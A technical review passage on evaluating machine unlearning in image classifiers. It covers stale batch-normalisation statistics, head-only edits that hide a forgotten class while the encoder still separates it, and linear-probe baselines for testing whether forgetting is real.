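The age of the statistics is a better explanation. Shen and Li measured the distance between each checkpoint's shipped statistics and statistics refitted on retained images, in units of each channel's standard deviation. The median distance was 0.00807 for the ten most displaced checkpoints and 0.00287 for the ten least displaced. Replacing some retained images with removed ones, in their original proportion, changed the statistics by only 0.00061 in both groups.

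Among the bad-teaching models, the correlation between the amount of data removed and the size of the shift was −0.211. This is further evidence that the removed images did not cause the shift, because if they had, models that lost more data should have shifted more.

However, the exchange of images is weak evidence about class removal, because MU-Bench removes random images and not the single-class batches that caused the collapse in the early runs of Jawandhia and colleagues. The closest evidence for class removal comes from CF-k, whose models are released with the original model's statistics. Those statistics include the removed class, and the refit hardly changed the models' accuracy. But the removed class contributed only a tenth of the images behind those statistics, whereas in an unlearning run with forget-only batches, the statistics could come almost entirely from that class. Shen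 and Li restrict their conclusion to the proportions of removed data in these releases.

Shen and Li also read the code for each method to see whether it updated the running statistics on batches containing removed data. They classified the methods before comparing the classifications with the shifts. The shifts averaged 1.899 pp for methods where most updates used such batches, compared with 0.034 pp for methods that never used them. Based on the exchange test, Shen and Li attribute the difference to updating the statistics while the weights were changing. That can't be the full explanation, because a retrained reference also updates its statistics during training. They acknowledge that they don't know which detail of a procedure makes its statistics stale.

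### Twins with identical weights

The link between stale statistics and larger shifts is a correlation, so Shen and Li also ran an experiment on models they trained themselves. They used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and VGG-16, a convolutional network with batch normalisation. They ran each unlearning procedure with and without updates to the stored statistics. The two models in each of the 90 pairs ended with identical weights, so any difference in accuracy between them came from the statistics. The retain-only fine-tuning that lost 9.5 points of test accuracy was part of this experiment.

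The loss was much larger for the kind of random relabelling that SalUn uses. The twin with frozen statistics had a test accuracy of 13.0%, compared with 88.8% for the normal twin.

Relabelling had also moved the weights much further from their starting point than fine-tuning had, which might alone explain why the statistics mattered more. To test this, Shen and Li ran three procedures at six strengths, with five random seeds for each. They plotted the gap in forget accuracy between twins against the distance the weights had moved.

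At the same distance, the gap for relabelling was 33.80 percentage points larger than the fine-tuning curve predicts, with an interval from 21.28 to 46.32. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm the old statistics do. This is plausible because weight changes of equal length can have very different effects on the values that reach the next layer.

Their planned main test was stricter and remained unresolved. They matched relabelling and fine-tuning runs whose weights had moved by nearly the same distance, and required the twins with frozen statistics to remain usable. Three pairs of settings matched on distance, but only one had frozen twins that remained usable on all five seeds. That pair differed by 0.07 pp, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences below 12.93 pp. The other two pairs differed by 13.04 and 51.37 pp, but their frozen twins remained usable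 on only three seeds and none, respectively.

The twins show that stored statistics can determine much of a model's behaviour. Most of the models behind the 33.80 pp result were too damaged for anyone to release, so this figure is a poor estimate of the effect in published checkpoints.

### When a verdict changes

Refitting batch-normalisation statistics can change whether a checkpoint passes MU-Bench's rule, which limits the gap between forget and test accuracy to 0.05. The bad-teaching checkpoint that passes has a gap of 0.0414, but refitting its statistics on retained images raises the gap to 0.0573, so the same weights fail.

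A refit can slightly change the accuracy of any model, including one that has never undergone unlearning. Shen and Li measured this variation and set an allowance of 0.736 pp for it. The checkpoint exceeds the limit by 0.730 pp, which is just within the allowance, so ordinary variation could explain the excess and the checkpoint isn't among their strongest cases.

Shen and Li found 14 changed verdicts in MU-Bench. Eight of the 71 passing CIFAR-100 models failed after the refit, four of the 42 failing ones passed, and two verdicts changed in the CIFAR-10 groups. When they used the published accuracies instead of their own recomputed ones, 12 of the 14 changes remained.

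Four changes exceeded the allowance, but not all of them are among those 12. Two come from MU-Bench's CIFAR-10 models and two from the class-removal release. The two CIFAR-10 changes also held in all ten refits. The class-removal models did not have ten refits, so their changes could not meet that condition.

To pass in the class-removal release, a model must have at least 95% accuracy on the retained classes and at most 10% on the removed class. A SalUn model without the automobile class failed with 94.97% on the retained classes, but reached 98.56% after the refit. An SSD model without the airplane class rose from 89.99% to 99.51%. Accuracy on the removed class stayed at or near zero for both. Both models had failed because of their shipped statistics, even though the unlearning was fairly successful.

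Across 32 comparisons between pairs of methods, the refit never changed which method looked better on forget accuracy and changed it three times on test accuracy.

A verdict can change easily only when a model is close to the limit, so Shen and Li trained another set of CIFAR-100 models with unlearning strengths chosen to bring them near it. After the refit, forget accuracy rose by more than this set's own margin of 1.868 pp in 20 of 45 models, and by 13.26 pp in one. None of the verdicts changed, although one was within 0.204 pp of changing. The refit usually widened the gap by raising forget accuracy more than test accuracy, but 30 of the models were already above the limit, where a wider gap does not affect the verdict. The number of changed verdicts in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many of its models are just below the limit.

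Shen and Li found no reliable shortcut for identifying the sensitive checkpoints. How far the weights had moved from the original model predicted the shift in only four of nine groups, all of them trained on CIFAR-10. But testing a checkpoint directly takes little computation. Ten refits took less than 40 minutes on part of one graphics processor.

### Quantisation scales

Developers estimate some of the scales used in quantisation, like batch-normalisation statistics, by running data through a finished model. Quantisation uses low-precision integers so that a model takes less computation to run. For 8-bit activations, each point in the network needs a scale to convert ordinary numbers into integers, which developers usually estimate from a few hundred examples. Any architecture can have these scales, including one without batch normalisation.

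Shen and Li fitted such scales on retained images for 118 MU-Bench models: 71 convolutional networks and 47 Swin transformers, which use LayerNorm. No model's forget, retain or test accuracy changed by more than the 1.2 pp margin. Even when they fitted the scales on removed images alone, only three convolutional networks exceeded the margin, one of them by 6.14 pp, and no transformer did.

This null result covers one 8-bit scheme with scales estimated from 512 images. It doesn't rule out larger effects from more severe compression, and it includes no language models.

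### Why other experiments found 78-point reversals

*The BatchNorm Illusion* reported changes in forget accuracy of up to 78 percentage points, while the median change among the displaced MU-Bench checkpoints was 2.247 percentage points. Shen and Li attribute most of the difference to the choice of models. The 78-point change came from self-trained models. Shen and Li counted only models that had passed their benchmark's own rule or, in the CIFAR-10 groups, models that the benchmark had released without a separate verdict for each method.

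The largest recoveries among the released checkpoints fit this explanation. They occurred in three SSD models, which gained up to 58.63 percentage points of accuracy on retained classes and had all failed their release's requirements as shipped. The comparison with the 78-point reversal is imperfect, though, because that reversal was in forget accuracy, and these three models did not regain accuracy on the removed classes.

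The SVHN twins are a closer match. In the relabelled models with frozen statistics, refitting the statistics raised forget accuracy by 79.6 percentage points on average. Before the refit, those models labelled only 13.0% of test images correctly, so the refit restored their general ability to classify images. The models would have failed a benchmark that requires good accuracy on retained data.

Bad statistics will not always be so obvious, because statistics computed from a single class can in principle suppress mainly that class. None of the released class-removal models shows this, but they represent only a few methods. Researchers developing a new method have no published criterion for filtering out broken runs, so they have more reason to refit the statistics than people reading a benchmark's final table.

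### Judging the model as shipped

Shen and Li accept that a model's accuracy with its shipped statistics is a valid result, but they argue against judging by it alone because the retrained reference's statistics always come from retained data. Neither release records which images produced the unlearned models' statistics or how they were computed, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between the unlearned and retrained models comes from mismatched statistics.

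This reply works well for the class-removal release, which includes references. It doesn't apply to MU-Bench's pass rule, which compares two accuracies of the same model. Shen and Li acknowledge that stale statistics cause the changed verdicts there, not a mismatch with a reference. The shipped result is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to deploy one of those models unchanged. The refit is still useful for comparing unlearning methods in research, because a method could lose points through stale statistics alone.

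Shen and Li recommend keeping the shipped batch-normalisation statistics and reporting how much accuracy changes when they are refitted, with a clear description of the refit. The description has to include how the images were prepared, because the wrong preparation roughly doubled the largest average shift in accuracy in an early version of their study.

They also checked how often papers mention the issue. From 52 unlearning papers they had collected, they kept the 42 that used the word "unlearn" at least 15 times. Of these, 19 compared convolutional networks that use batch normalisation with a retrained reference. Only four of the 19 mentioned batch-normalisation layers or their statistics. One was the PURGE paper, in which Jawandhia and colleagues remark that researchers rarely document the problem. The other three mentioned them only two or three times each, and none treated the statistics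 as a factor in the comparison.

The 52 papers were not a random sample of the field. In the 15 that never mention batch-normalisation statistics, readers can't tell from the text whether the unlearned model and its reference got their statistics in comparable ways, though the teams may have handled them consistently.

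## How can accuracy on a forgotten class fall to zero while the encoder still recognises it?

In the released class-removal models that Shen and Li refitted, accuracy on the removed class stayed at or near zero even where the refit repaired the rest of the model, so stale statistics don't explain the low accuracy. The encoders may still separate the class, though, because changing a single number in the head can reduce its accuracy to zero in any architecture without changing any feature vectors.

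### A head-only example

Suppose an encoder turns each image into two numbers, called features. Cat images land within one unit of the point (2, 0), dog images within one unit of (−1, 2), and horse images within one unit of (−1, −2). The head uses these three points as its weight vectors, and its biases are 0. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by the class's matching weight, then adds the products and the bias. A cat image at (2, 0.5) scores 4 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for horse.

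The table gives the scores for cat, dog and horse in that order, followed by the resulting label.

| Head | Cat image at (2, 0.5) | Dog image at (−1, 2) | Horse image at (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, −1, −3: cat | −2, 5, −3: dog | −2, −3, 5: horse |
| Cat bias lowered from 0 to −10 | −6, −1, −3: dog | −12, 5, −3: dog | −12, −3, 5: horse |
| Cat weights turned from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) | −4, −1, −3: dog | 2, 5, −3: dog | 2, −3, 5: horse |

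Either edit reduces forget accuracy on the cats to 0%, while all the dogs and horses keep their correct labels. The cats' features still lie around (2, 0), well away from those of the other animals, and a rule that picks the nearest of the three centres would label every cat correctly.

Lowering the cat bias can't reduce accuracy on the retained classes. If the model labelled a dog correctly, only the cat score falls, so the label doesn't change. If it mistook the dog for a cat, the label may change to the class with the next-highest score, which may be correct. Turning the cat weight vector is riskier, because a vector that points away from cats points partly towards dogs and horses. In the table, the dog image's cat score rises from −2 to 2. With cat weights of (−6, 0), it would reach 6, and the model would label the dog a cat.

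### The bias shortcut in trained networks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested the bias edit on trained ResNet-18 models. Their method, BiasShift, subtracts a constant from the bias of each forgotten class and changes nothing else. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 cut accuracy on the forgotten class's test images from 93.20% to 0%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, higher than for the retrained reference or any of the seven published methods compared. The edit took less than a hundred-thousandth of the retraining time. BiasShift also cut forgotten-class accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

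Ordinary training also lowers the bias of a missing class. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, one training example with correct label y gives the bias of class k the gradient

∂L/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k = y, and p_k otherwise,

where p_k is the probability that the model assigns to class k. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the bias of the correct class and lowers all the others. If the training data contain no cats, every example pushes the cat bias down. This happens in retain-only fine-tuning and in retraining from scratch, and Zheng and colleagues found lowered biases after both. A low bias is therefore not in itself a sign of failed unlearning.

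Zheng and colleagues score each model by 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the distance between the average bias of the forgotten classes and that of the retained ones. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, their scores correspond to gaps of about 15 for BiasShift, 0.64 for SCRUB, 0.16 for the retrained reference and 0.06 for SalUn. SCRUB's gap alone could change a label only where the original model rated the class less than about twice as probable as the runner-up, and few confidently recognised images meet that condition. Lowering the bias can stop a model from predicting a class, but most of the forgetting in SCRUB and SalUn must come from changes to the head's weights or the encoder.

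After BiasShift, anyone with the head can tell which class the developer removed, because its bias is far below the rest. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a privacy leak and propose two remedies. One trains the head on the forget set with the gradient of the forgotten class's bias reversed, then repairs the head on retained data. The other penalises any forgotten-class bias that falls below a chosen floor. Both reached 0% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 with much less conspicuous biases.

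However, both remedies freeze the encoder, so its features are identical to the original model's. Normal-looking biases are therefore no evidence that the encoder has forgotten anything. The leak is also a minor concern in class removal, since anyone who can query the model can notice that it never predicts "cat".

### Neural collapse and a turned weight vector

The weight edit depends on how the features and the head are arranged. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a regular arrangement that emerges when training continues until the training error is close to zero. The features of images in the same class cluster tightly around their class mean. The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. Each weight vector in the head points in the same direction as the mean of its class, and the head in effect picks the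 class with the nearest mean.

The example above roughly follows this pattern. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten.

In a fully collapsed model, reversing a class's weight vector is enough to remove that class from the outputs. Suppose there are ten classes, including cat and dog, with class means and weight vectors of length 1 and no biases. After the cat vector is reversed, a cat image scores −1 for cat and about −0.11 for every other class, so it is never labelled "cat". A dog image scores 1 for dog, about 0.11 for cat and about −0.11 for the rest, so it is still labelled "dog". Forget accuracy is 0% and retain accuracy is 100%, with no change to the encoder.

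Gao and colleagues proved that NegGrad leads to a similar head. They assumed that the original model had collapsed and that its class means μ stayed fixed during unlearning. At the minimum of the NegGrad objective with weight decay, the weight vectors for the forgotten class k and for each retained class i are

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k and w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_k,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's vector points directly away from its own images, and the retained classes' vectors lean towards them. If the model chooses the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the features, class k always comes last on its own training images.

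That corollary covers only the forgetting. It also ranks classes by angle, whereas an ordinary head's scores also depend on the length of the weight vectors. A long reversed vector can therefore score highest on retained images, as (−6, 0) does. Experiments are needed to determine whether NegGrad preserves retain accuracy in a real head.

### Training only the head

Gao and colleagues ran each of seven unlearning methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the head alone. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, with each of the ten classes forgotten in turn. SVD suppresses directions in feature space typical of the forget class, without further training. The original model scored 93.98% on both retained and forgotten classes.

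| Method | Retained classes, whole network | Retained classes, head only | Forgotten class, whole network | Forgotten class, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 94.26% | 93.20% | 47.67% | 0.00% |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85% | 93.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random relabelling | 92.93% | 93.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SalUn | 93.19% | 93.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SVD | 92.02% | 93.53% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
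| SCRUB | 91.37% | 93.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UNSIR | 91.84% | 94.48% | 0.48% | 0.00% |

For six of the seven methods, leaving the encoder unchanged gave better accuracy on the retained classes. Someone choosing between the two versions by the usual scores would pick the one with the unchanged encoder, which cannot have removed anything from the encoder.

The result is less consistent when more classes are removed. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, head-only NegGrad+ lowered retain accuracy to 66.85%, compared with 70.80% for the whole-network version and 74.47% for the original model. SVD left about half of the forgotten images correctly labelled, whether it was applied to the head or the whole network. The other head-only runs kept forget accuracy below 5% and retain accuracy above 73%.

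These runs show that changing the head alone is enough to bring accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. To test whether the head also causes the drop when a method can change every layer, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between each class's weight vector in the head and the mean of that class's encoder features, after centring the means and scaling both vectors to length 1. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In CIFAR-10 models with one class forgotten, the distance stayed about the same for the retained classes but grew markedly for the forgotten one. Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment.

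Misalignment explains how a model can mislabel every example of a well-separated class, but it doesn't by itself show that the encoder has kept too much. A retrained reference should be misaligned too, since nothing in its training pulled the cat weights towards the features of cats. Showing that the encoder has kept too much requires evidence from the features themselves. Gao and colleagues trained a new linear head on the frozen features and recovered much of the lost accuracy. During random relabelling, the model's own accuracy on the class fell to almost zero within a few iterations, while its features stayed almost as separable as before.

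### Identical outputs, different features

Forget accuracy is a coarse score, but even a finer comparison of outputs would not reliably expose a head-only edit. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a perfect match with the retrained reference's outputs does not show that the encoder has forgotten the class.

Their proof uses directions in feature space that don't affect the head's scores. Suppose the example had a third feature with a weight of 0 for all three classes. A second model could then be identical to a retrained reference except that the third feature is 7 higher for every image in the forget set. The two models' scores would agree exactly, but anyone who reads the third feature could pick out the forget set. In the general version, the head's weight matrix W has some non-zero vector z with Wz = 0, and the second model adds z to the features of the forget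 set. Such vectors always exist when there are more features than classes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores.

The theorem implies that no score computed only from outputs on the training images, including one from a membership-inference attack, can guarantee matching features. But it shows only that a model with matching outputs but different features can exist, not that any unlearning method produces one, and Yong and colleagues call the result modest. Their evidence about real methods comes from a separate comparison with ten retrained models.

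A mismatch in features also isn't necessarily a failure. Rotating all the feature vectors, and the head's weights to match, changes the features without changing the outputs or the information the features contain. Two retrained references can differ in this way. The encoder fails only if its features contain extra information about the forget data, which the shift by z adds but a rotation doesn't.

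### Forgetting a hundred ImageNet classes

Most of these experiments remove a few classes from small data sets, but Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 to 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images. They compared encoders using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two encoders agree on which images resemble each other. A score of 100% means complete agreement, and rotating the features doesn't change the score.

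Kim and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 using gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn, each run on the forget set alone. The resulting models had 11% to 20% accuracy on the retained training images, compared with 76.0% for the retrained reference. Their CKA with the reference was below 10% on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Developers often add retained data to random relabelling and SalUn, so these results are weak evidence of how those fuller versions would perform at this scale.

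Another group of methods looked successful when judged by accuracy. Pseudo-labelling, which relabels each forget image with the retained class that the original model finds most likely, left 1.0% accuracy on the forget set and 79.5% on the retain set. DUCK, which moves the features of each forget image towards the nearest wrong class, left 0.9% and 74.6%. On Office-Home, their CKA with the reference was about 91%, but the original model already had 89.8% before any unlearning. Every method's encoder remained closer to the original than to the reference.

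Kim and colleagues also repeated the methods with only the last layer trainable. For several methods, this gave similar accuracies and features to training every layer. Since last-layer training doesn't change the encoder, training every layer must have changed it little in these cases. They suggest that optimisation lowers the loss in the easiest way, which is by changing the head. SCRUB fits neither of the two groups. It kept 67.3% accuracy on the retain set and a CKA of 68.9%, so it neither ruined the encoder nor left it almost unchanged.

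### Removing the close relatives too

Removing randomly chosen classes is a weak test of the encoder. If a developer removes one breed of dog and keeps dozens, the reference model retrained without that breed learns almost the same features as the original model. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the 100 ImageNet classes whose average features were most similar to those of a second data set. The second data set was Office-Home, DomainNet (a general image collection) or CUB (photographs of 200 bird species).

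They then tested how well the features sorted the second data set. They gave each test photograph the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in feature space. The neighbours came from the 80% of the photographs set aside for this purpose. Before unlearning, this method gave 43.4% accuracy on the birds. The table shows the results after removal of the 100 classes most similar to CUB. CU is contrastive unlearning, which tries to separate the features of forget images from those of retained images.

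| Model | Forget set accuracy | Retain set accuracy | Bird species by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 74.9% | 23.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.7% | 78.6% | 37.3% |
| DUCK | 6.8% | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| CU | 0.5% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Pseudo-labelling nearly matched the reference model on forget accuracy, but its features identified bird species 13.4 points more accurately. On Office-Home, with the 100 classes closest to it removed, the gap was 10.1 points. These results are the most direct evidence here of an encoder failure under influence removal, because the reference model never saw the removed classes. CU fell below the reference, but it also lost 31.5 points of retain accuracy, so general damage is a more likely cause than thorough forgetting.

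The result for pseudo-labelling and DUCK is more convincing because of how Kim and colleagues chose the training settings. They selected the number of training passes partly by a score that rises with similarity to the reference's features, then reused those settings in this harder test.

Two newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, showed similar patterns when random classes were removed. Those models started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes most of the ImageNet-1K classes. Even their "retrained" references had probably seen the forgotten classes, so the ResNet-50 results are easier to interpret.

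### When suppressing the output is enough

People who can use a model only through a website that returns a label can't inspect its features. If a developer wants the service to stop naming a class, lowering one bias may be a good solution. Yong and colleagues accept that output scores remain useful in such settings. Like an output filter, the edit achieves a limited form of concept removal but not influence removal.

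The argument weakens if the service returns scores as well as labels. In the example with the lowered bias, the cat image scores −6 for cat, while the dog and horse images score −12. A user who labels every image with a cat score above −9 as a cat has a working cat detector again, without access to any weights. Converting the scores into probabilities doesn't prevent this if the service reports very small probabilities precisely enough.

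Releasing the weights makes recovery even easier, because anyone can then raise the suppressed bias, replace the head, or use the encoder for another task, as Kim and colleagues did with the bird photographs.

Further training can also bring a class back. Gao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning image generators on seemingly unrelated pictures restored erased concepts. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned classifiers on five images of the forgotten class and counted the training passes until the models recognised at least 90% of its test images.

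Seven of ten retrained references also reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes, so recovery alone doesn't prove that an encoder had kept the class. SSD models reached it in all three runs, after 25 to 35 passes, and still labelled 79% to 83% of the retained classes' test images correctly, compared with 36% to 58% for the recovered references. POUR-D, a method designed to change the features, reached it in two of three runs, after 15 or 16 passes. Models from both methods recovered faster and with less damage to other classes, which suggests that both methods left something useful in the encoder, although three runs per method is a small sample.

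SCRUB reached the threshold in four or five passes, but its accuracy on the retained classes was 0%. A model that labels every image a cat would get the same result, so this speed isn't evidence that a cat detector survived. Amnesiac unlearning never reached the threshold in three runs, which shows that it resists this particular attack with five images and a limited number of passes.

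## What does a linear probe's accuracy say about forgetting?

An edited head can hide a class that the encoder still separates from the others. To test the encoder, an evaluator therefore replaces the head with a linear probe, which is a new head trained on the frozen features. If the probe labels most images of the forgotten class correctly, the encoder still separates that class. This doesn't show that anything from the deleted images survives, because a model that never saw them can also score highly. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, such a model scored higher than the original model.

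### Training and scoring a probe

The evaluator first freezes the weights and puts any batch-normalisation layers in evaluation mode, so that the running statistics can't change either. The next step is to pass labelled images through the encoder φ and store their feature vectors. These images include the forgotten class, with its correct label. The evaluator then looks for the matrix V and vector c that minimise the average of

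−log softmax(Vφ(x) + c)_y

over the images x and their labels y. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the probability of the correct label. Only V and c change. Finally, the evaluator measures the probe's accuracy on held-out test images, separately for the forgotten class and the retained ones.

After a head-only edit, the probe is as accurate as on the original model, apart from small random differences in its own training.

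A linear probe is deliberately weak. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has 5,130 trainable parameters, against the network's roughly 11 million, so it must rely mostly on distinctions the encoder already makes. But the labels help it a lot. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on the full training set, which on CIFAR-10 includes 5,000 images of each class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) warn in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that a test guided by labelled examples may build a new region for the forgotten class even if little recoverable structure remains.

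### The retrained baseline

Features learned from other animals may already group cat images together, so a probe trained on labelled cat images can separate them from other classes even if the encoder was never trained on any. Developers rely on this transfer whenever they reuse an encoder for a new task.

Gao and colleagues removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and retrained a ResNet-18 on the other nine. On average, probes on the retrained models correctly labelled 77.35% of the removed class's test images, compared with 94.02% for probes on the original model and 10% for random guessing. Most of the class's separability was therefore present in models trained without any of its images.

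The probe gap takes this into account:

probe gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned model − probe accuracy on the retrained reference,

with both accuracies measured on the forgotten class. The first row of the table gives the reference's probe accuracy in six experiments by Gao and colleagues. The other rows give probe gaps in percentage points, calculated from their published averages. The original model has undergone no unlearning, so its row is the gap of an encoder that hasn't changed at all.

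| Encoder | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference (accuracy) | 77.35% | 67.33% | 85.20% | 60.94% | 46.40% | 30.36% |
| Original model | +16.67 | +26.67 | −10.20 | +14.96 | +14.40 | +35.72 |
| Random relabelling | +15.14 | +22.92 | −6.20 | +11.14 | +11.60 | +27.46 |
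| SalUn | +15.22 | +22.30 | −7.40 | +11.72 | +9.20 | +26.16 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | +12.36 | +23.11 | −11.40 | +13.56 | +9.60 | +33.46 |
| UNSIR | +7.94 | +3.26 | −11.60 | +6.70 | +14.80 | +30.74 |
| SCRUB | −2.56 | +10.90 | −12.80 | +5.98 | +9.60 | +26.54 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.26 | +6.58 | −18.00 | +1.38 | +11.60 | +24.32 |
| SVD | −15.55 | +16.25 | −18.20 | +13.14 | +14.00 | +33.28 |

For a single CIFAR-10 class, random relabelling and SalUn leave about nine-tenths of the original model's gap. Both reached 0% forget accuracy on test images, so the probe shows that the forgetting is only apparent, which the usual score does not. If the goal is influence removal, both methods are good candidates for encoder failure. SCRUB's gap of −2.56 is too small to interpret, because the standard deviation of its probe accuracy across the ten classes was 8.03 points. NegGrad+ is clearly below the reference.

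These verdicts don't carry over well to other settings. When the developer removes three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one, NegGrad+ goes from 10 points below the reference to almost 7 above it. SVD goes from 15.55 points below to 16.25 above, though with three classes removed its own head also failed, still labelling 57.43% of those classes' images correctly.

An average can also hide large differences between classes. Dehghani and colleagues publish probe accuracies for each CIFAR-10 class on Swin-T, a transformer. SCRUB's average gap from retraining there is only +0.48 points, but the gap for individual classes ranges from −11.0 points for automobiles to +15.9 for cats.

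### A baseline above the original model

On CIFAR-100 with one class removed, the probe gap can't detect failed unlearning. The retrained reference scores 85.20%, higher than all seven unlearning methods, so their gaps are all negative. A negative gap would normally suggest that a method forgot more than retraining did. But here the original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 75.00% and also has a negative gap, of −10.20 points.

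Chance may account for part of this difference. Gao and colleagues tested five CIFAR-100 classes with only 100 test images each, so each average covers 500 images. The probe labelled 426 of them correctly on the retrained references and 375 on the original model. If the choice of images were the only source of error, each percentage would have a standard error of about two points, too little to explain a difference of ten. The choice of classes is a bigger concern, because the original model's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.64 points across the five. Five other classes could have given a very different average.

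The scoring may also overstate how well a probe recognizes the forgotten class in the retrained reference. Accuracy on the forgotten class counts only images that belong to it, so a probe can raise this score by assigning that label too often, which lowers its accuracy on the retained classes. The reference's accuracy on the retained classes is 76.01% with its own head and 74.09% with the probe, a net loss of about 190 of the 9,900 test images, compared with about 8 for the original model. If most of the 190 received the forgotten class's label, the probe would be assigning that label wrongly about twice as often as correctly. This is only a possible explanation, because the published averages don't show which labels those images received. An evaluator could check it by also reporting what share of the images the probe labels "cat" are cats.

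The baseline also depends on which related classes remain in the training data. When Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, they took two whole groups of related classes, such as the large carnivores together with the large herbivores and omnivores. A probe on the reference model then reached only 60.94% accuracy. A model retrained without bears still learns from leopards, lions and wolves, unless the whole group is removed. This fits the earlier bird experiment, in which removing the closest relatives revealed differences between encoders.

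With a pretrained encoder, the gap may be close to zero even before unlearning. Gao and colleagues also tested vision transformers that started from ImageNet weights and then trained briefly on CIFAR-10. Probes scored 98.17% on the original model and 97.71% on the reference, so the unchanged encoder had a gap of only 0.46 points. The reference had never trained on the CIFAR-10 images of the removed class, but ImageNet has many similar pictures. Calculating the original model's gap first is therefore useful, because unless that gap is clearly positive, a small or negative gap for an unlearned model provides very little evidence about forgetting.

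### Why one CIFAR-10 baseline is 77% and another 45%

Yong and colleagues also trained probes on ResNet-18 models with one CIFAR-10 class removed, but probe accuracy on their retrained baseline was 45.14%, 32 points below the average Gao's team reported. The table shows their results, with the gaps calculated from their figures. Boundary Shrink moves the decision boundary so that images from the removed class fall into neighbouring classes. POUR-P applies a projection to the final features and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

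| Model | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Probe gap | Probe accuracy, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | +53.06 | 98.11% |
| Retrained reference | 45.14% | 0 | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | +0.88 | 98.08% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38% | +4.24 | 85.19% |
| UNSIR | 54.18% | +9.04 | 23.91% |
| SSD | 70.24% | +25.10 | 97.37% |
| POUR-D | 70.24% | +25.10 | 96.50% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 74.68% | +29.54 | 97.45% |
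| POUR-P | 83.38% | +38.24 | 98.10% |

The two protocols differ in several ways:

- Probe training: Yong and colleagues used ten passes of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. Gao and colleagues don't state their probe's settings.
- Scored images: Gao's team scored the probe on test images. Yong's team scored it on the forget set, which was also part of the probe's training data.
- Forgotten class: the 77.35% is an average over all ten classes. The 45.14% appears to come from airplanes alone, the class that Yong's team names as forgotten in its plot of the features.
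- Encoder training: Yong's team started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and trained for 50 passes. Gao's team started from random weights and allowed up to 200 passes for the references.

Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Some of them should have the opposite effect. For example, scoring a probe on its own training images normally raises its accuracy. The choice of forgotten class can matter a great deal. In the Swin-T experiments of Dehghani and colleagues, the retrained baseline ranged from 46.6% for cats to 78.8% for automobiles. But the baseline for airplanes was 75.2%, which is above average.

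Because the references disagree, taking a baseline from another paper can change the conclusion. SSD's 70.24% is 25 points above the reference that Yong's team trained, which suggests that SSD left a good deal of information about the forgotten class in the encoder. The same score is 7 points below the 77.35% from Gao's team and would look like thorough forgetting against that baseline. The unlearned model and its reference need the same encoder training, the same forgotten class and the same probe.

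### Control tasks

Language model researchers had already found a related problem: a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task itself, even when the features hardly represent it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. They first trained probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech, using features from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

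Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

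Selectivity can also change which of two sets of features looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. Similarly, using the same probe on both encoders cancels the effect of its capacity on the probe gap only if both sets of features are equally easy to memorise.

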